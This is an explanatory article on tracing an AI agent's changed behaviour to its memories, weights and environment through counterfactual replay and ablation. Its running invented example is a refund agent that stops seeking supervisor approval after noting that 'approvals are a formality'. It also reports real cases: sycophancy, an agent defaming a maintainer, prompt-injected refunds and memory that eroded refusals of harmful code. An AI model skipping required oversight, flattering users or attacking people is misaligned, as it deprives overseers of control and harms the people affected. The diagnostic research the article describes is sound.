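# Tracing changes in an AI agent to its memories and past inputs by counterfactual replay and ablation

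## What does it mean to say that a past input changed an agent?

Counterfactual replay and ablation are methods for finding which parts of an AI agent's past made it behave as it does now. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a search engine, a file system or a payment service, so that it can carry out multi-step tasks. On its own, a language model works from a context window, the limited amount of text it can process at one time, and keeps none of that text after the conversation ends.

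Developers therefore give agents ways to keep information from the past. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (Lam, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a move from stores with fixed rules for saving and fetching text to stores that the agent itself adds to, summarises, rewrites and prunes. When a fixed reference store returns a wrong passage, the error affects only that retrieval, but an error in a store that the agent keeps rewriting can persist and build up. An agent in its second month of use may therefore behave differently from the agent its developer tested, and somebody will want to know which inputs caused the difference.

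### Where an agent keeps its past

The agent state is everything that determines how the agent will act next, and it has five parts. The weights are numbers, set in training, that the model uses to turn input text into output text. The instructions are text that the developer or operator gives the model in every session, often including a description of the agent's character and role. The memory store is text outside the model that persists between sessions, and software adds parts of it to the context when they seem relevant. The current context is everything the model has as input now. The environment is what the agent's tools act on, such as files, databases, queues and other people's settings.

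Surveys of agent memory mostly classify it by storage medium. *AI Meets Brain* (2025) divides it into parameters, context window and external store, while *Learning to Remember* (2026) groups current systems into non-parametric memory, parametric memory and memory for agent evolution. The environment should be included too, because an agent that changed a setting last week will encounter the changed setting today.

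The boundaries between these categories are not always clear. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) describes systems that hold memories in small trained modules attached to a model whose own weights stay frozen, so these memories fall somewhere between text and weights. *Forgetting Without Restarting* (Yao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) lists several layers within a single running session: the transcript, summaries the model has written of older turns, plain-text memory, pending plans for tool use, and a cache of intermediate results from text the model has already processed. One sentence from a user can be in several of these layers at once, sometimes only as a paraphrase.

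### Two routes to a lasting effect

An input can keep affecting an agent because the agent reads it again. Somebody says something in March, the software saves it or the agent writes a note about it, and in May a search of the store puts that text back into the context. The weights don't change between March and May. Changes to the environment also affect the agent through its context, since they reach the model only through what a tool returns.

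A past input can also change an agent through a weight update. The developer trains the model further on past conversations, which changes the weights and makes some responses more likely and others less. The conversations then affect the agent without being retrieved, and a reviewer can't remove their effect by finding and deleting a sentence. *Layered Mutability* (Tallam, 2026) distinguishes editing the agent's self-description, which changes the instruction, from editing the weights, which changes the interpreter of the instruction.

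Both routes may contribute to the same change. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it more flattering and quicker to validate whatever users said. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) names a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a likely contributor, along with other changes that had each looked beneficial alone. It adds that stored user memory made the flattery worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect. OpenAI called this an early assessment and did not report a measurement of how much each factor contributed.

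### An invented example

Take a customer-service agent for an online shop. At release it asked a human supervisor before paying any refund above $500. Forty sessions later it no longer does: in session 41 a customer asks for $640 back and the agent pays at once. Nobody has touched its instructions. Its memory store holds several notes that might be responsible:

- the complaint (session 9), a customer's message about waiting forty minutes for the supervisor's answer;
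- the remark (session 17), in which the supervisor wrote that there was no need to check "ones like this";
- the lesson (session 18), a note the agent wrote to itself after reading the remark: approvals are a formality, so decide quickly;
- the summary (session 31), also the agent's own, recording a $720 refund paid directly to a pleased customer.

The change may also have causes outside the memory store. After session 30, the shop trained the model further on conversations that customers had rated highly. And since about session 25, the supervisor's status in the ticket system has usually been "away".

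### The effect as a difference between two outcomes

Let Y be 1 if the agent pays a refund above $500 without asking, and 0 if it asks. Let m be the input under suspicion. The effect of m is then

E[Y with m] − E[Y without m],

where E is the expected value, the average over many runs. The average matters because a language model picks its words partly at random, so the same agent with the same request may ask once and pay the next time. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, builds a whole method on this point: changing one step of an agent's run gives a spread of outcomes, and the effect is the shift in that spread. If the agent pays without asking in 90% of runs with the lesson in its store and in 30% of runs with the lesson deleted, the effect of the lesson is 0.60.

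Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, defines the effect of a treatment on a unit as its response under the treatment minus the same unit's response under a control. *Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026) applies this notation to language-model systems, writing Y(a) for the outcome under a decision a, such as a changed prompt template. An effect is always relative to the alternative. In an example from Greenland (2005), *Epidemiologic measures and policy formulation*, smoking a pack a day can cause lung cancer relative to not smoking and prevent it relative to smoking two packs.

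Only one of the two outcomes ever happens. Session 41 took place with the lesson in the store, so we cannot observe how that session would have gone without it. Holland calls this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference and compares two cases. A pupil who spends a year on a new arithmetic course cannot also spend that year on the old one. Anyone can flick a light switch both ways and look, but this test relies on the assumption that the room stays the same between flicks, so one flick is weak evidence if the lamp has been flickering all evening.

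A developer who saved an agent's state can restore it, remove a past input and run the same request again, whereas nobody can remove a lesson from a child and repeat the test. The comparison still assumes that the restored copy behaves as the original would have. Repeated runs help account for some of the random variation in the agent's behaviour.

Comparing logged sessions with and without the lesson is a poor substitute for replay. The software fetches the lesson when a request looks like a refund dispute, so the two groups of sessions differ in what customers wanted as well as in what the agent read.

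### Ablation, replay and attribution

Ablation means removing or neutralising one part of the agent's state or history to see what changes. In the example, the shop deletes the lesson and puts the $640 request to the agent again. Counterfactual replay restores an earlier state, changes one thing in the history and runs the agent from there. The shop might go back to session 17, remove the supervisor's remark and rerun the later sessions. The two methods overlap. *Bridge Evidence* (2026), for example, deletes one of the ten documents a search agent sees at one step, keeps the logged steps before that one, and runs the agent onward.

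Such tests are meant for attribution, which means identifying which inputs produced the change and how much of it is due to each. When the change comes through a weight update, the equivalent is training-data attribution, which estimates how the trained model would differ if the developer had left out, reweighted or changed a given conversation.

Even someone who reads the transcript carefully can blame the wrong step. Shah's example is also a refund agent, which receives a customer message containing a hidden instruction to pay in full. The step that calls the refund tool seems to be the cause, but it only carries out a decision the agent made one step earlier. Shah reports that language models asked to identify the step at fault from a transcript were right about 14% of the time at best on Who&When, a 2025 benchmark for this task. Newer models may well do better, but they would still be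 judging from the record without changing anything to test their answer.

These methods can only test causes that someone has already thought of. Holland stresses that statistics measures the effects of causes, while an investigator usually starts from an effect and wants its cause. If nobody at the shop considers the supervisor's "away" status as a possible cause, deleting notes won't reveal it.

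### Direct and total effect

The remark and the lesson are not independent, because the agent wrote the lesson after reading the remark. Suppose that without the remark it would never have written the lesson, and that the shop measures how often the agent pays without asking in each of four conditions (the numbers are invented):

| | Lesson in the store | Lesson absent |
|---|---|---|
| Remark in the store | 90% | 30% |
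| Remark absent | 85% | 10% |

The total effect of an input is its effect when everything downstream is free to respond. Without the supervisor's remark, there would be no lesson, and the rate would be 10% instead of 90%, so the total effect is 80 points. The direct effect is the input's effect when everything downstream is held fixed. Removing the remark but keeping the lesson in the store lowers the rate by only 5 points.

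Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, explains the difference with a drug that gives patients headaches, for which they take aspirin, which alters how well the drug works. A doctor needs the total effect to decide whether to prescribe the drug to people with their present aspirin habits, and the direct effect at a stated level of aspirin to decide whether to tell them to avoid aspirin. The level must be stated because the direct effect can vary with it. In a linear system it would be the same at every level, but in the table it is 5 points with the lesson present and 20 with the lesson absent. Pearl calls the direct effect "controlled" if the experimenter picks the level, and "natural" if the intermediate stays at whatever value it would have had without the treatment. In the example that value is no lesson, so the natural direct effect is 20 points.

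All of these numbers are correct, but they suit different decisions. A technician choosing what to delete tonight should use the 5, leave the remark alone and look at the lesson. A manager deciding whether supervisors may make such remarks in future should use the 80. Over a long history, the same choice is between fixed-log replay, which keeps every later input as recorded, and recollection, which lets later inputs change.

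### Four readings of "without"

The word "without" in the definition is ambiguous. Greenland gives the example of a heavy smoker who develops lung cancer at 51 and dies of it at 54. We can't say how long he would have lived without the fatal cancer until we specify how it is prevented or removed. If he had never smoked, he would have lived longer, perhaps by decades, since his heart would have been healthier too. If a new drug had cleared the tumour, he might have died of a heart attack soon afterwards.

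For the supervisor's remark there are at least four ways.

| Reading | What the shop does | What stays in place |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted | Removes the stored remark before session 41 | The lesson, the later refunds, any training on session 17 |
| Replaced | Puts inert text of the same length in its slot | The same, and the length and layout of the context |
| Read but not learned from | Leaves session 17 as it was, but blocks any note or weight update that came out of it | What the agent did in session 17 and how people responded |
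| Never happened | Returns to session 17, leaves the remark out and runs every later session again | Only what came before the remark |

Deletion is the easiest intervention to carry out, but its results are also the easiest to overinterpret. Yao and colleagues found that deleting the stored record left summaries and plans derived from it intact, and the agent kept revealing the deleted item as before. Their standard for comparison is a twin agent that never observed the item. But the twin still receives all the other outside inputs exactly as recorded, so it doesn't show what would have happened if the remark had never been made and customers had gotten different answers.

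Replacing text instead of removing it guards against a different mistake. Removal shortens the context and may disturb the agent whatever the text said. *Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It* (2026) checks for this with robot controllers. When the experimenters swapped a robot's history for a reconstruction of the same history, the robot still succeeded in 48 of 48 runs with one controller and 47 of 48 with another. A history from a run with the opposite target redirected the robot towards that target, so the content of the history affected what the robot did. In *DriftGuard* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the replacement is a version of the suspect memory that a language model has rewritten to remove a harmful directive and keep the harmless facts. The comparison therefore shows the effect of the directive, which might differ from the effect of the whole memory.

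A small case shows how far the readings can diverge. Irfan, Khatim and Arief (2026), in *D'BEAST*, trained a simulated driving agent that learns by updating a table of values, one for each action in each situation. They then recomputed the table from the same training log in two ways. One skipped every update from a bad experience, such as leaving the road, which is close to "read but not learned from". The other kept those updates but removed the penalty, which is a kind of replacement. On one stage of the course, the original agent reached the goal from all 40 test starts. The agent that skipped the bad experiences reached it from 27, and the agent that kept them without penalties reached it from 9.

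For one decision in the same study, the order was reversed. The agent braked and steered left instead of driving straight on because of a single earlier departure from the road. It drove straight on when the replay skipped that experience, but its decision did not change when the replay kept the experience and removed only the penalty. So neither reading always gives the larger effect. Irfan and colleagues also note that their replay does not model how retraining would have changed the agent's exploration, which rules out the "never happened" reading. A table of values is far simpler than a language model, so the sizes of these gaps will not carry over, but the same ambiguity applies to language models.

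### What hangs on the answer

The right repair depends on the answer. If the agent goes back to asking after the shop deletes the lesson, that may be enough, provided the agent does not write the lesson again. If the agent still pays at once with an empty memory store, the shop should suspect the training after session 30, and may have to return to the earlier weights or retrain. If the agent still pays at once with both the earlier weights and an empty memory store, the shop should look at the ticket system and the supervisor who is always "away".

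OpenAI's remedies in 2025 were divided in the same way. It edited the system prompt (the model's standing instructions) late on a Sunday to reduce the flattery, and began restoring the previous version of the model on Monday. A full rollback doesn't require knowing which change was at fault, but it also removes any improvements the update made.

Sometimes the state needed for a test is missing. In February 2026 an agent called MJ Rathbun published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer of the plotting library Matplotlib, after he rejected its code. Its character file contained the line "Don't stand down" and an invitation to the agent to edit the file. In the AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), Shambaugh considers whether the operator wrote the file to be so combative or the agent made it that way through its own edits, and he thinks the truth is probably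 somewhere in between. The operator does not know when the key lines were added. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that he had also been switching between models from several companies, so the weights were changing too. A dated history of the file would show who added each line, but finding out whether a line produced the attack would still require running the agent without it.

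## How is an agent re-run with part of its past changed?

### Why the transcript is not enough

The way to explain an agent's failure with the least computation is to give the transcript to a language model, called a judge, and ask which step went wrong. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) ran the Who&When benchmark's three original judging procedures on current models, which named the exact step in 14.7% to 37.5% of its 184 annotated failures. The 14% accuracy that Shah reports for judges on this benchmark is therefore out of date. The paper's own method, which first works out which steps used the results of which earlier steps, reached 52.7%.

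*Who&When Pro* (2026) creates failed runs in which the faulty step is already known, so annotators don't have to argue afterwards about which step was at fault. Its pipeline replays the opening of a successful run exactly, injects an error at the next step and lets the run continue. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark keeps only the injections that turn a success into a failure. This gives 12,326 failed runs.

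Judges score much better on these runs. On 300 of the text runs, Deng and colleagues report scores of 64.3% to 71.7% for the plain procedures and 80.3% for their own. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) leaves out the benchmark's single-agent runs because attribution on them is "nearly saturated". But it isn't clear that the judges find errors by comparing steps. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) trained a simple word-based classifier that scores each step without comparing it to any other. In the two agent systems whose runs include the agent's written reasoning, it found the faulty step in 95% and 100% of cases. GPT-4.1, given the whole run, found it in only 58.8% of cases in the second system.

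In that system, the written reasoning stops after the step with the injected error, so the faulty step can be found without examining the error itself. Picking the last step with any reasoning is right 99.7% of the time. Xu and Gao fine-tuned four judges on the benchmark's labels, and all four scored at least 99.7%. When Xu and Gao then filled the empty later steps with plausible reasoning, the judges' scores fell by 31 to 99 points.

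Developers mostly want to explain errors that arise naturally, and scores on injected errors may not carry over to them. On a third benchmark, AFTraj, a word-based classifier that reads one turn at a time found 65.7% of injected errors and 20.0% of natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48.1% and 54.5%. Xu and Gao caution that the two kinds of error also come from different kinds of task, which may account for part of the gap.

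Collecting more transcripts does not solve the problem either. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) examined which channels successful attacks use to reach an agent. They used ActBench, a collection of 24,000 runs on 300 pairs of tasks, each pair with a harmless and an attacked version. Of the 9,199 successful attacks on tasks they could label, 84.9% came through service responses, the text that an outside service returns to the agent. That share closely matches the makeup of the tasks, since 84.6% of the labelled pairs were built to deliver the attack that way, so it does not show that agents are more vulnerable to service responses. After adjustment for the type of behaviour and the attack method, the odds ratio between service responses and local files was 1.15, with an interval from 0.63 to 2.02, so either channel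 could be the more dangerous one. Pakhomov and Nijkamp declared the measurement non-evaluable. Similarly, if the lesson in the refund example was in the context in 85% of the sessions where the agent paid without asking, that would mean little without knowing how often the lesson was in the context across all sessions.

Zhang (2026), in *Credit Without Ground Truth*, compared step scores with the effects measured in actual re-runs. A model with 7 billion parameters played ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks. Zhang adapted two training methods that score every step of a run for its contribution to the outcome. One uses a larger model as judge. The other, implicit credit, is based on the probability the model assigns to the agent's action when given the run's outcome. Zhang then ranked the steps of each run by score and by measured effect. A rank correlation of 1 would mean the same order,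 and 0 would mean no relation. The median correlation was 0.114 for the judge, with an interval from 0.027 to 0.168, which is slightly better than chance. For implicit credit it was 0.019, with an interval that includes zero, so Zhang detected no relation.

### The procedure

Suppose the shop wants to know whether the lesson ("approvals are a formality") made the agent pay $640 in session 41. To find out, it needs recordings that began long before that session. While the agent runs, the software logs everything that enters it from outside: customers' messages, notes fetched from the memory store, and replies from tools. It also logs the model's outputs. Shah treats the model call as the only part of a run that can't be reliably recomputed, so logging only the inputs is not enough.

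The software also saves checkpoints at chosen moments. A checkpoint is a copy of the agent state from which a run can resume. According to Pakhomov and Nijkamp, it must hold both the history the agent sees and an executable state, which consists of the environment and the running process.

To restore a checkpoint, the shop can load the saved copy, or it can start from a clean environment and repeat the recorded actions up to the moment of interest. In the second case, the software repeats the model's original choices without letting it choose again. *AgenTracer* (2025) used counterfactual replay and fault injection to label failures, but Pakhomov and Nijkamp relate an objection from *Who&When Pro* that AgenTracer regenerates the whole run, so the part before the change can drift as well. Nobody has reported how often this happens. With either restoration method, the shop should first continue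 a restored copy without any edit and check that it behaves like the original. The measured rate of agreement is the replay certificate, which a later section covers.

The next step is the edit, which should change only one thing. Here the shop removes the lesson from the notes that the software fetched for session 41.

The agent then continues from that point many times with the edit and many times without it. Suppose it pays without asking in 18 of 20 unedited runs and 6 of 20 edited ones. The difference is 60 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 36 to 84. The shop would need four times as many runs to halve the width of that interval.

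Small effects are expensive to measure. Zhang restored 172 steps and continued each from the original action and from four alternatives, 16 times per action, and then did all of it again with fresh random seeds, which makes 27,520 continuations. The measured effect of a step was

A = p(original action) − average of p(each of the four alternatives),

where p is the share of continuations that succeed. The effects in the two batches had a correlation of 0.736. The rank correlation across all the steps was only 0.330, although within single runs the order was more stable. For just 3 of the 172 steps did the second batch's interval exclude zero. Sixteen continuations per action were therefore enough to pick up large effects, but not to put all the steps in order of importance.

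In the last step, the shop should compare the edited runs with the unedited re-runs, not with the original session 41. An investigator picks a run because it failed, so its failure rate is 100% by selection, but the same action might succeed fairly often on another try. Zhang guarded against this in a test on 30 failed runs. The test used three scores to choose the step at which to intervene in each run, then a first batch of continuations to find the alternative action that worked best at that step. For two of the three scores, fresh continuations from that alternative succeeded 8.5 percentage points more often than fresh continuations from the original action.

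To test whether the score found the right step, Zhang applied the same procedure at a randomly chosen step. The scored steps did better by only 3.3 points, with an interval from −2.1 to 13.3. A good alternative may be available at many points in a run, so finding one does not show that the run went wrong there. The same problem can arise with methods like *REFLECT* (2026), which proposes a faulty step, replays the run with a repair written for that diagnosis, and uses a change of outcome as evidence for the diagnosis. A helpful message might make the run succeed at whatever step it is inserted. Pakhomov and Nijkamp note that *REFLECT* includes controls for this, with placebo repairs and repairs at the wrong step.

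### Five operations on a step

Shah describes a run as a sequence of states, actions and observations. At step k, the agent chooses an action a_k based on the state s_k, which contains its instructions, tool descriptions and all messages so far. It then receives an observation o_k from the tool. At the end, a scoring function gives the run an outcome y between 0 and 1. Shah's software, Causal Agent Replay, offers five operations that an investigator can use to change a run at any step. The agent then makes all later decisions itself.

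| Operation | What the investigator does at step k | In session 41 |
|---|---|---|
| Resample | Changes nothing and lets the same model choose its action again | The agent decides again whether to ask |
| Action | Forces a particular action | The agent asks the supervisor |
| Observation | Replaces the tool's reply | The ticket system shows the supervisor as available |
| Context | Edits the text the agent decides from | The lesson is missing from the fetched notes |
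| Policy | Puts a different model in charge from here on | The weights from before session 30 take over |

Forcing an action shows how much depends on that step, but not why the agent chose its original action. If the shop forces the agent to ask the supervisor, the unapproved payment will disappear, but the shop will learn nothing about the role of the lesson or the training. Editing the context tests a suspected memory, and changing the policy tests a suspected weight update. If the policy is changed at step k, the replacement model still inherits every choice the original model made before then, so the result won't show what the earlier weights would have done from the start.

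Shah bases attribution on resampling. The investigator doesn't need a theory about what went wrong, because they can resample each step in turn and see where a new draw changes the outcome.

### Four ways to edit a history

The context operation does not specify what the edited text should contain. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sort the possible edits into four classes, each useful for answering a different question about the refund agent.

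In a healed history, the investigator corrects an error in place or substitutes a correct history. The shop would rewrite the lesson to state the real policy, that refunds above $500 need approval. If the agent goes back to asking for approval, the error in the lesson mattered. But the corrected lesson also reminds the agent of the rule, which could have an effect that deleting the lesson would not. The shop could check this by also running a replay with the lesson deleted.

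A provenance swap changes only the source label and leaves the words alone. The lesson is a note the agent wrote itself, so a swap can test whether the agent would follow it as readily if the same words were labelled as coming from a customer or a tool. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment by Chen and colleagues, who took wrong claims from a model's own reasoning and presented them, byte for byte, as coming from a user, a tool or a memory. The rate at which models openly corrected the claim rose by 23 to 93 points. The experiment used single claims in short mathematics and logic problems, so it doesn't establish how a source label affects an agent over weeks of work, but it is a reason to keep the label fixed when testing something else.

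The third class is the placebo history, which replaces the original with inert text, as the first section described. Pakhomov and Nijkamp also include synthetic histories with idealised content in this class, but these are not really placebos, because the new content can itself affect behaviour. They cite an experiment with repeated social dilemmas, games in which each player gains by cheating the other. The experimenters replaced nearly all of an 80-round record with invented rounds of cooperation, and one model's cooperation rose from 6.9% to 97.4%. The record stayed the same length, so length can't explain the change. But the experiment doesn't show whether cooperation rose because the old rounds were removed or because the model followed the example of the new ones.

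In counterfactual injection, the investigator does the opposite and adds an error, an outdated value or a faulty summary to a history that had none. The shop could add the lesson to a copy of the agent from the week of release and see whether it stops asking. If it does, the lesson is enough to produce the behaviour in that agent. This would not show that the lesson produced it in session 41, where the complaint, the summary and the retrained weights were also present. Xu and Gao's results also suggest that an error written by an experimenter can look quite different from one an agent makes itself.

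### Why resampling an early step re-rolls the later ones

An investigator might resample a run with three steps, in which the agent looks up the order, decides whether to ask for approval, and then pays or asks. In this example, the agent skips approval half the time at the second step, and nothing about the lookup affects this. In the recorded run, it skipped approval.

If the shop resamples the second step, the agent pays without asking in 50% of the new runs. The bad outcome was certain in the recorded run, so the shift is 50 points. Resampling the lookup instead gives the same shift, because the agent then has to repeat the second step and again skips approval half the time. An irrelevant lookup therefore seems to matter as much as the decision itself. Shah points out that the size of the effect can't locate the cause, because resampling a step also resamples every random choice after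 it.

One remedy would be to use the same random draws for the later choices in both versions, so that any difference between them comes from the resampled step. Shah considers this hard for language models, because the contexts soon diverge, and leaves it for later work. He instead uses a point-of-commitment rule, which takes the cause to be the latest step whose effect has a confidence interval that excludes zero. In the example, resampling the final payment changes nothing, since the agent has already decided to skip approval, so the rule correctly picks the second step. Shah tested the rule on a synthetic model of the same shape, with three steps and a decisive middle one, and it identified the middle step.

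### A cause, or the last chance of rescue?

The rule works in that example because a single step determines the outcome. Real runs often include a weak check after the mistake, and then the rule gives a different kind of answer.

In this example, which uses invented numbers, an agent writes a plan, rereads the shop's policy, and then carries out the plan. The plan leaves out approval in 20% of runs, and rereading the policy catches the omission only 5% of the time. In the recorded run, the plan left out approval and the agent didn't catch it. The expected results of resampling each step are as follows:

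| Step resampled | New runs that pay without asking | Shift from the recorded run | Rise in risk from the choice actually made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the plan | 19% | 81 points | 76 points |
| Rereading the policy | 95% | 5 points | 5 points |
| Carrying out the plan | 100% | 0 | 0 |

With enough runs, the rule selects the rereading, because that is the latest step with any effect. Most people would say the plan was the mistake, since the rereading was only the agent's last chance to notice it.

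Which step gets the blame also depends on how many re-runs the shop can do. In 20 re-runs of the rereading, about one will end in a rescue. That is too few for the interval to exclude zero, so the rule selects the plan. In 200 re-runs, there will be about ten rescues, which is enough for the rule to select the rereading instead.

The last column can be used to get round this without extra runs. Resampling step k gives the probability of failure when everything before step k stays as recorded. Subtracting the figure for step k from the figure for step k+1 shows how much the agent's actual choice at step k raised the probability of failure, compared with a fresh choice by the same agent. The plan raised it from 19% to 95%. In the first example, the same subtraction gives zero for the lookup and 50 percentage points for the decision. The results are noisier, because each is a difference between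 two estimates.

So the rule finds the last point at which a new decision could still have saved the run. This helps someone decide where to place a safeguard, but it is not the usual meaning of "cause", and researchers in this field do not agree on one. Deng and colleagues define the decisive error as the earliest erroneous step whose correction would make the run succeed, which in the table is the plan. *CoEvo-RSI*, which uses the same benchmark, describes it as the step at which the failure becomes unrecoverable, which is closer to Shah's rule. A case from Who&When shows how the two definitions can select different steps. One agent fetches a film ranking at step 12, another overlooks a film in it while comparing two lists at step 16, and the wrong total appears at step 19. The annotators blame step 16, and so do Deng and colleagues. If an agent that repeated step 19 sometimes went back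 to the lists and noticed the missing film, the point-of-commitment rule would select step 19 instead.

A further limit, which matters more for memories, is that resampling only detects choices that could have gone the other way. In the figures from the first section, the agent pays without asking in 90% of runs with the lesson in its store, so resampling the decision shifts the outcome by 10 points, while deleting the lesson shifts it by 60. If the lesson made the agent pay without asking every time, resampling would show no effect at any step, even though the lesson was entirely responsible for the behavior. An investigator who suspects a memory therefore has to edit it.

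Shah also validated the method only on synthetic models in which he had planted the cause, so it is unknown how often the method finds the right step when a real agent fails. For failures that occur only when two steps are both wrong, he adds a second method based on Shapley values, described in a later section.

### Editing the history in a damaged environment

Suppose the shop corrects the agent's whole history, so that every note says to ask first. The ticket system still lists weeks of large refunds that nobody approved, because editing the agent's memory doesn't undo what it did while acting on the bad note. When the agent looks up past cases, it finds those refunds and may treat them as precedent.

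Pakhomov and Nijkamp call the result a controlled direct effect, with the environment held as it turned out. They add that a healed history and a damaged environment may never have occurred together naturally. The agent would be reading notes about a policy that everyone follows alongside records in which nobody follows it. To measure the total effect, the shop must either go back to before the event or change the history and the environment together.

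Coding agents show how large the difference can be. Jin, Tung and colleagues (2026), in *ChainSWE*, gave seven models 100 chains of related bugs from 54 Python projects, 304 bugs in all. In one condition, the experimenters reset the repository before each bug, so that it held the correct human fixes for all the earlier ones. In another, the agent inherited the repository as its own earlier fixes had left it, but started a fresh conversation. In a third it inherited both the repository and the earlier conversation. On average the models solved these shares of the bugs:

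| | Repository with correct earlier fixes | Repository with the agent's own earlier fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh conversation | 58.9% | 36.5% |
| Earlier conversation kept | not tested | 36.9% |

An investigator who looked only at the right-hand column would find that the conversation made a difference of 0.4 points, and might conclude that the agent's past hardly affected its work. But resetting the repository makes a difference of 22 points. That past was in the files, where no edit to the conversation could reach it. (The two figures on the right come from separate runs whose repositories diverged along the way, so they are not a strict test with the environment held fixed. GPT-5.5 was an exception among the models, going from 42.2% to 46.8% with the conversation kept.)

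The gap also grows along the chain, as expected if errors accumulate. GPT-5.5 solved 61.2% of first bugs with resets and 62.5% without. On third bugs, it solved 75.9% with resets and 28.2% without. Jin and colleagues examined 663 failures on later bugs in inherited repositories, all by agents that kept their full transcript within each session. In 318 of these cases, the same model solved the bug after a reset. They attribute these 318 failures to the inherited state, though some will be due to chance, since a model can pass on one attempt and fail on another. Where they could trace a failure to a single shared file, the usual cause was work the agent had earlier left undone. Repairing the transcript would not add the missing code.

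*ChainSWE* varied the repository and never edited a history, so it is evidence only about the environment. It also kept only chains in which another model, Qwen3.7-Max, had solved more than half the bugs with resets. This was done so that the bugs would not be too hard, but it favours the reset condition and probably makes the gap larger than it would be on an ordinary run of bugs. The reset repository also contains correct fixes, so the comparison is with a past in which all the earlier work was right, not one in which the agent had done nothing.

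### What must have been kept

A replay requires the exact model weights or continued access to that version of the model. Someone must also have saved the settings for choosing words at random, the instructions, the tool descriptions and the full text of every message as the model received it. Logs written for human readers often leave out the system prompt or shorten long tool results, so a replay based on them would give the model different text from the original run.

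The shop must keep dated versions of the memory store so that it can restore an earlier one. An agent that rewrites its notes will have a different store in June from the one it had in session 41. The shop must also record which notes the software fetched, since a note can be in the store without ever reaching the context.

The environment is usually the hardest part to reproduce. Saved tool replies are enough only while the agent makes the same calls as before. After an edit, it may look up a different order or write to the supervisor, and the log will contain no reply for that call. The shop therefore needs a working copy of the ticket and payment systems as they were at the time, and the copy must not be able to move real money. Shah puts tools with real side effects outside the scope of his method and uses simulated ones in his demonstrations. Pakhomov and Nijkamp add the state of the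 running process to what must be copied, including the current position in any random number sequence the environment uses.

Few researchers seem to have had all of this. Pakhomov and Nijkamp used two language models to classify 41 papers on agent failures. One model found a single paper whose method restores an executable state in the middle of a run and continues the same agent from it, and the other found three. The models worked from short summaries of papers on the team's own reading list, so these counts are rough and the true number may be higher.

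If only the messages were saved, the shop can still run a smaller test. It can give the model the recorded context from just before the payment, with and without the lesson, and count how often the model's next action is to pay. This measures the lesson's effect on that one decision, but not on what would have happened afterward. The test also requires access to the model. Outside investigators of the July 2026 Hugging Face incident, in which AI agents broke into that company's systems, could not query the main model involved.

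## Does removing the memory undo the changed behaviour?

The bluntest test the shop can run is to empty the agent's memory store, removing the complaint, the remark, the lesson and the summary together, and then repeat the $640 request. If the agent then asks for approval, something in the store was making a difference, though the test can't show which note it was.

Whether that result would be news depends on what else has changed. Calls to a language model are usually stateless, which means that the model keeps nothing from one call to the next. Each time, the software sends the instructions, the fetched notes and the request, and the model produces its next action with probability

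P(action | W, x),

where W stands for the weights and x for the whole text the model receives. (The settings for choosing words at random matter too, but assume they stay the same.) Emptying the store and restoring the original instructions returns x to what it was at release. If nobody has trained the model since, W is the same as well, and the probabilities can't differ from those at release. The agent goes back to its old behaviour whatever the notes contained.

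Tallam discusses a planned study in which one condition restores an agent's original self-description and clears its memory. The text sent to the model then matches the control condition byte for byte, so a return to baseline would follow by construction and could not support any claim about how memories work.

A full wipe therefore mainly tests the assumptions behind it. If the wiped agent still pays at once, either W or x isn't what the shop thinks it is. The cause might be the retraining or the ticket system, but it might also be a copy of a note that survived in a summary, or a newer model that the hosting company now serves under the same name.

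If the weights and the test environment stay the same, an agent's score before it gathered any memories is also its score after losing all of them. Researchers who publish scores from before and after an agent gathered memories have therefore already done the full ablation. These scores can show how strongly memory affects behaviour, but finding out which feature of the memory is responsible requires placebo histories or partial removal.

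### How much difference a memory can make

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested a coding agent running on Qwen3-Coder-480B that had written strategies for itself over three rounds of fixing real software bugs. When asked for harmful code, the agent refused 99.4% of requests without its strategies and 54.4% with them. With the strategies, 20.6% of requests produced successful harmful code, up from 0.6%, and about a quarter of the responses were neither refusals nor successes. The study compared having the strategies with having nothing in their place, so some of the drop in refusals might come from having any long block of coding advice in the context.

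In a second experiment, Shao and colleagues wrote the memories themselves. They gave the agent 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a record of past actions and their ratings, followed by a new request for which the highly rated action was wrong. In one medical case, Gemini 2.5 Pro reassured a person who had been shot and advised them to breathe deeply. The average rate of unsafe answers across seven models was 71.8%, compared with zero for every model without the records. Because they chose the records and requests to conflict, the result shows how far a bad history can mislead an agent, but little about how often agents collect such histories.

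In their third experiment, whose setting is close to the shop's, the agent gathered its own history. It was built on Qwen2.5-72B and dealt with simulated customers for 100 rounds, answering ten test requests every ten rounds. Its safety held steady until round 60 and then collapsed. The logs show that between rounds 50 and 60 the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. Shao and colleagues conclude that it had learned to link refunds with ratings.

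That explanation is plausible, but it comes from reading the log. They could have tested it by restoring the memory store from round 60, deleting that one record and repeating the ten requests. The next section covers this kind of test. There were also only ten requests, so each changed answer moves the rate by 10 percentage points, and a single simulated history can't show whether sudden collapses are typical.

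An agent's memories can have this effect even if all its past tasks were harmless. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let agents gather experience only from harmless tasks, such as finding items on a website or moving objects around a simulated house. They then gave the agents harmful tasks, with and without the stored experience. The models' weights stayed the same throughout. The table gives the range across seven models for experience collected in advance.

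| Test | Harmful tasks | Rise in the share that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| BrowserART (web browsing) | 100 | 6 to 14 points |
| Agent-SafetyBench (web tasks only) | 657 | 1.8 to 6.7 points |
| SafeAgentBench (household tasks) | 269 | 3.3 to 11.9 points |

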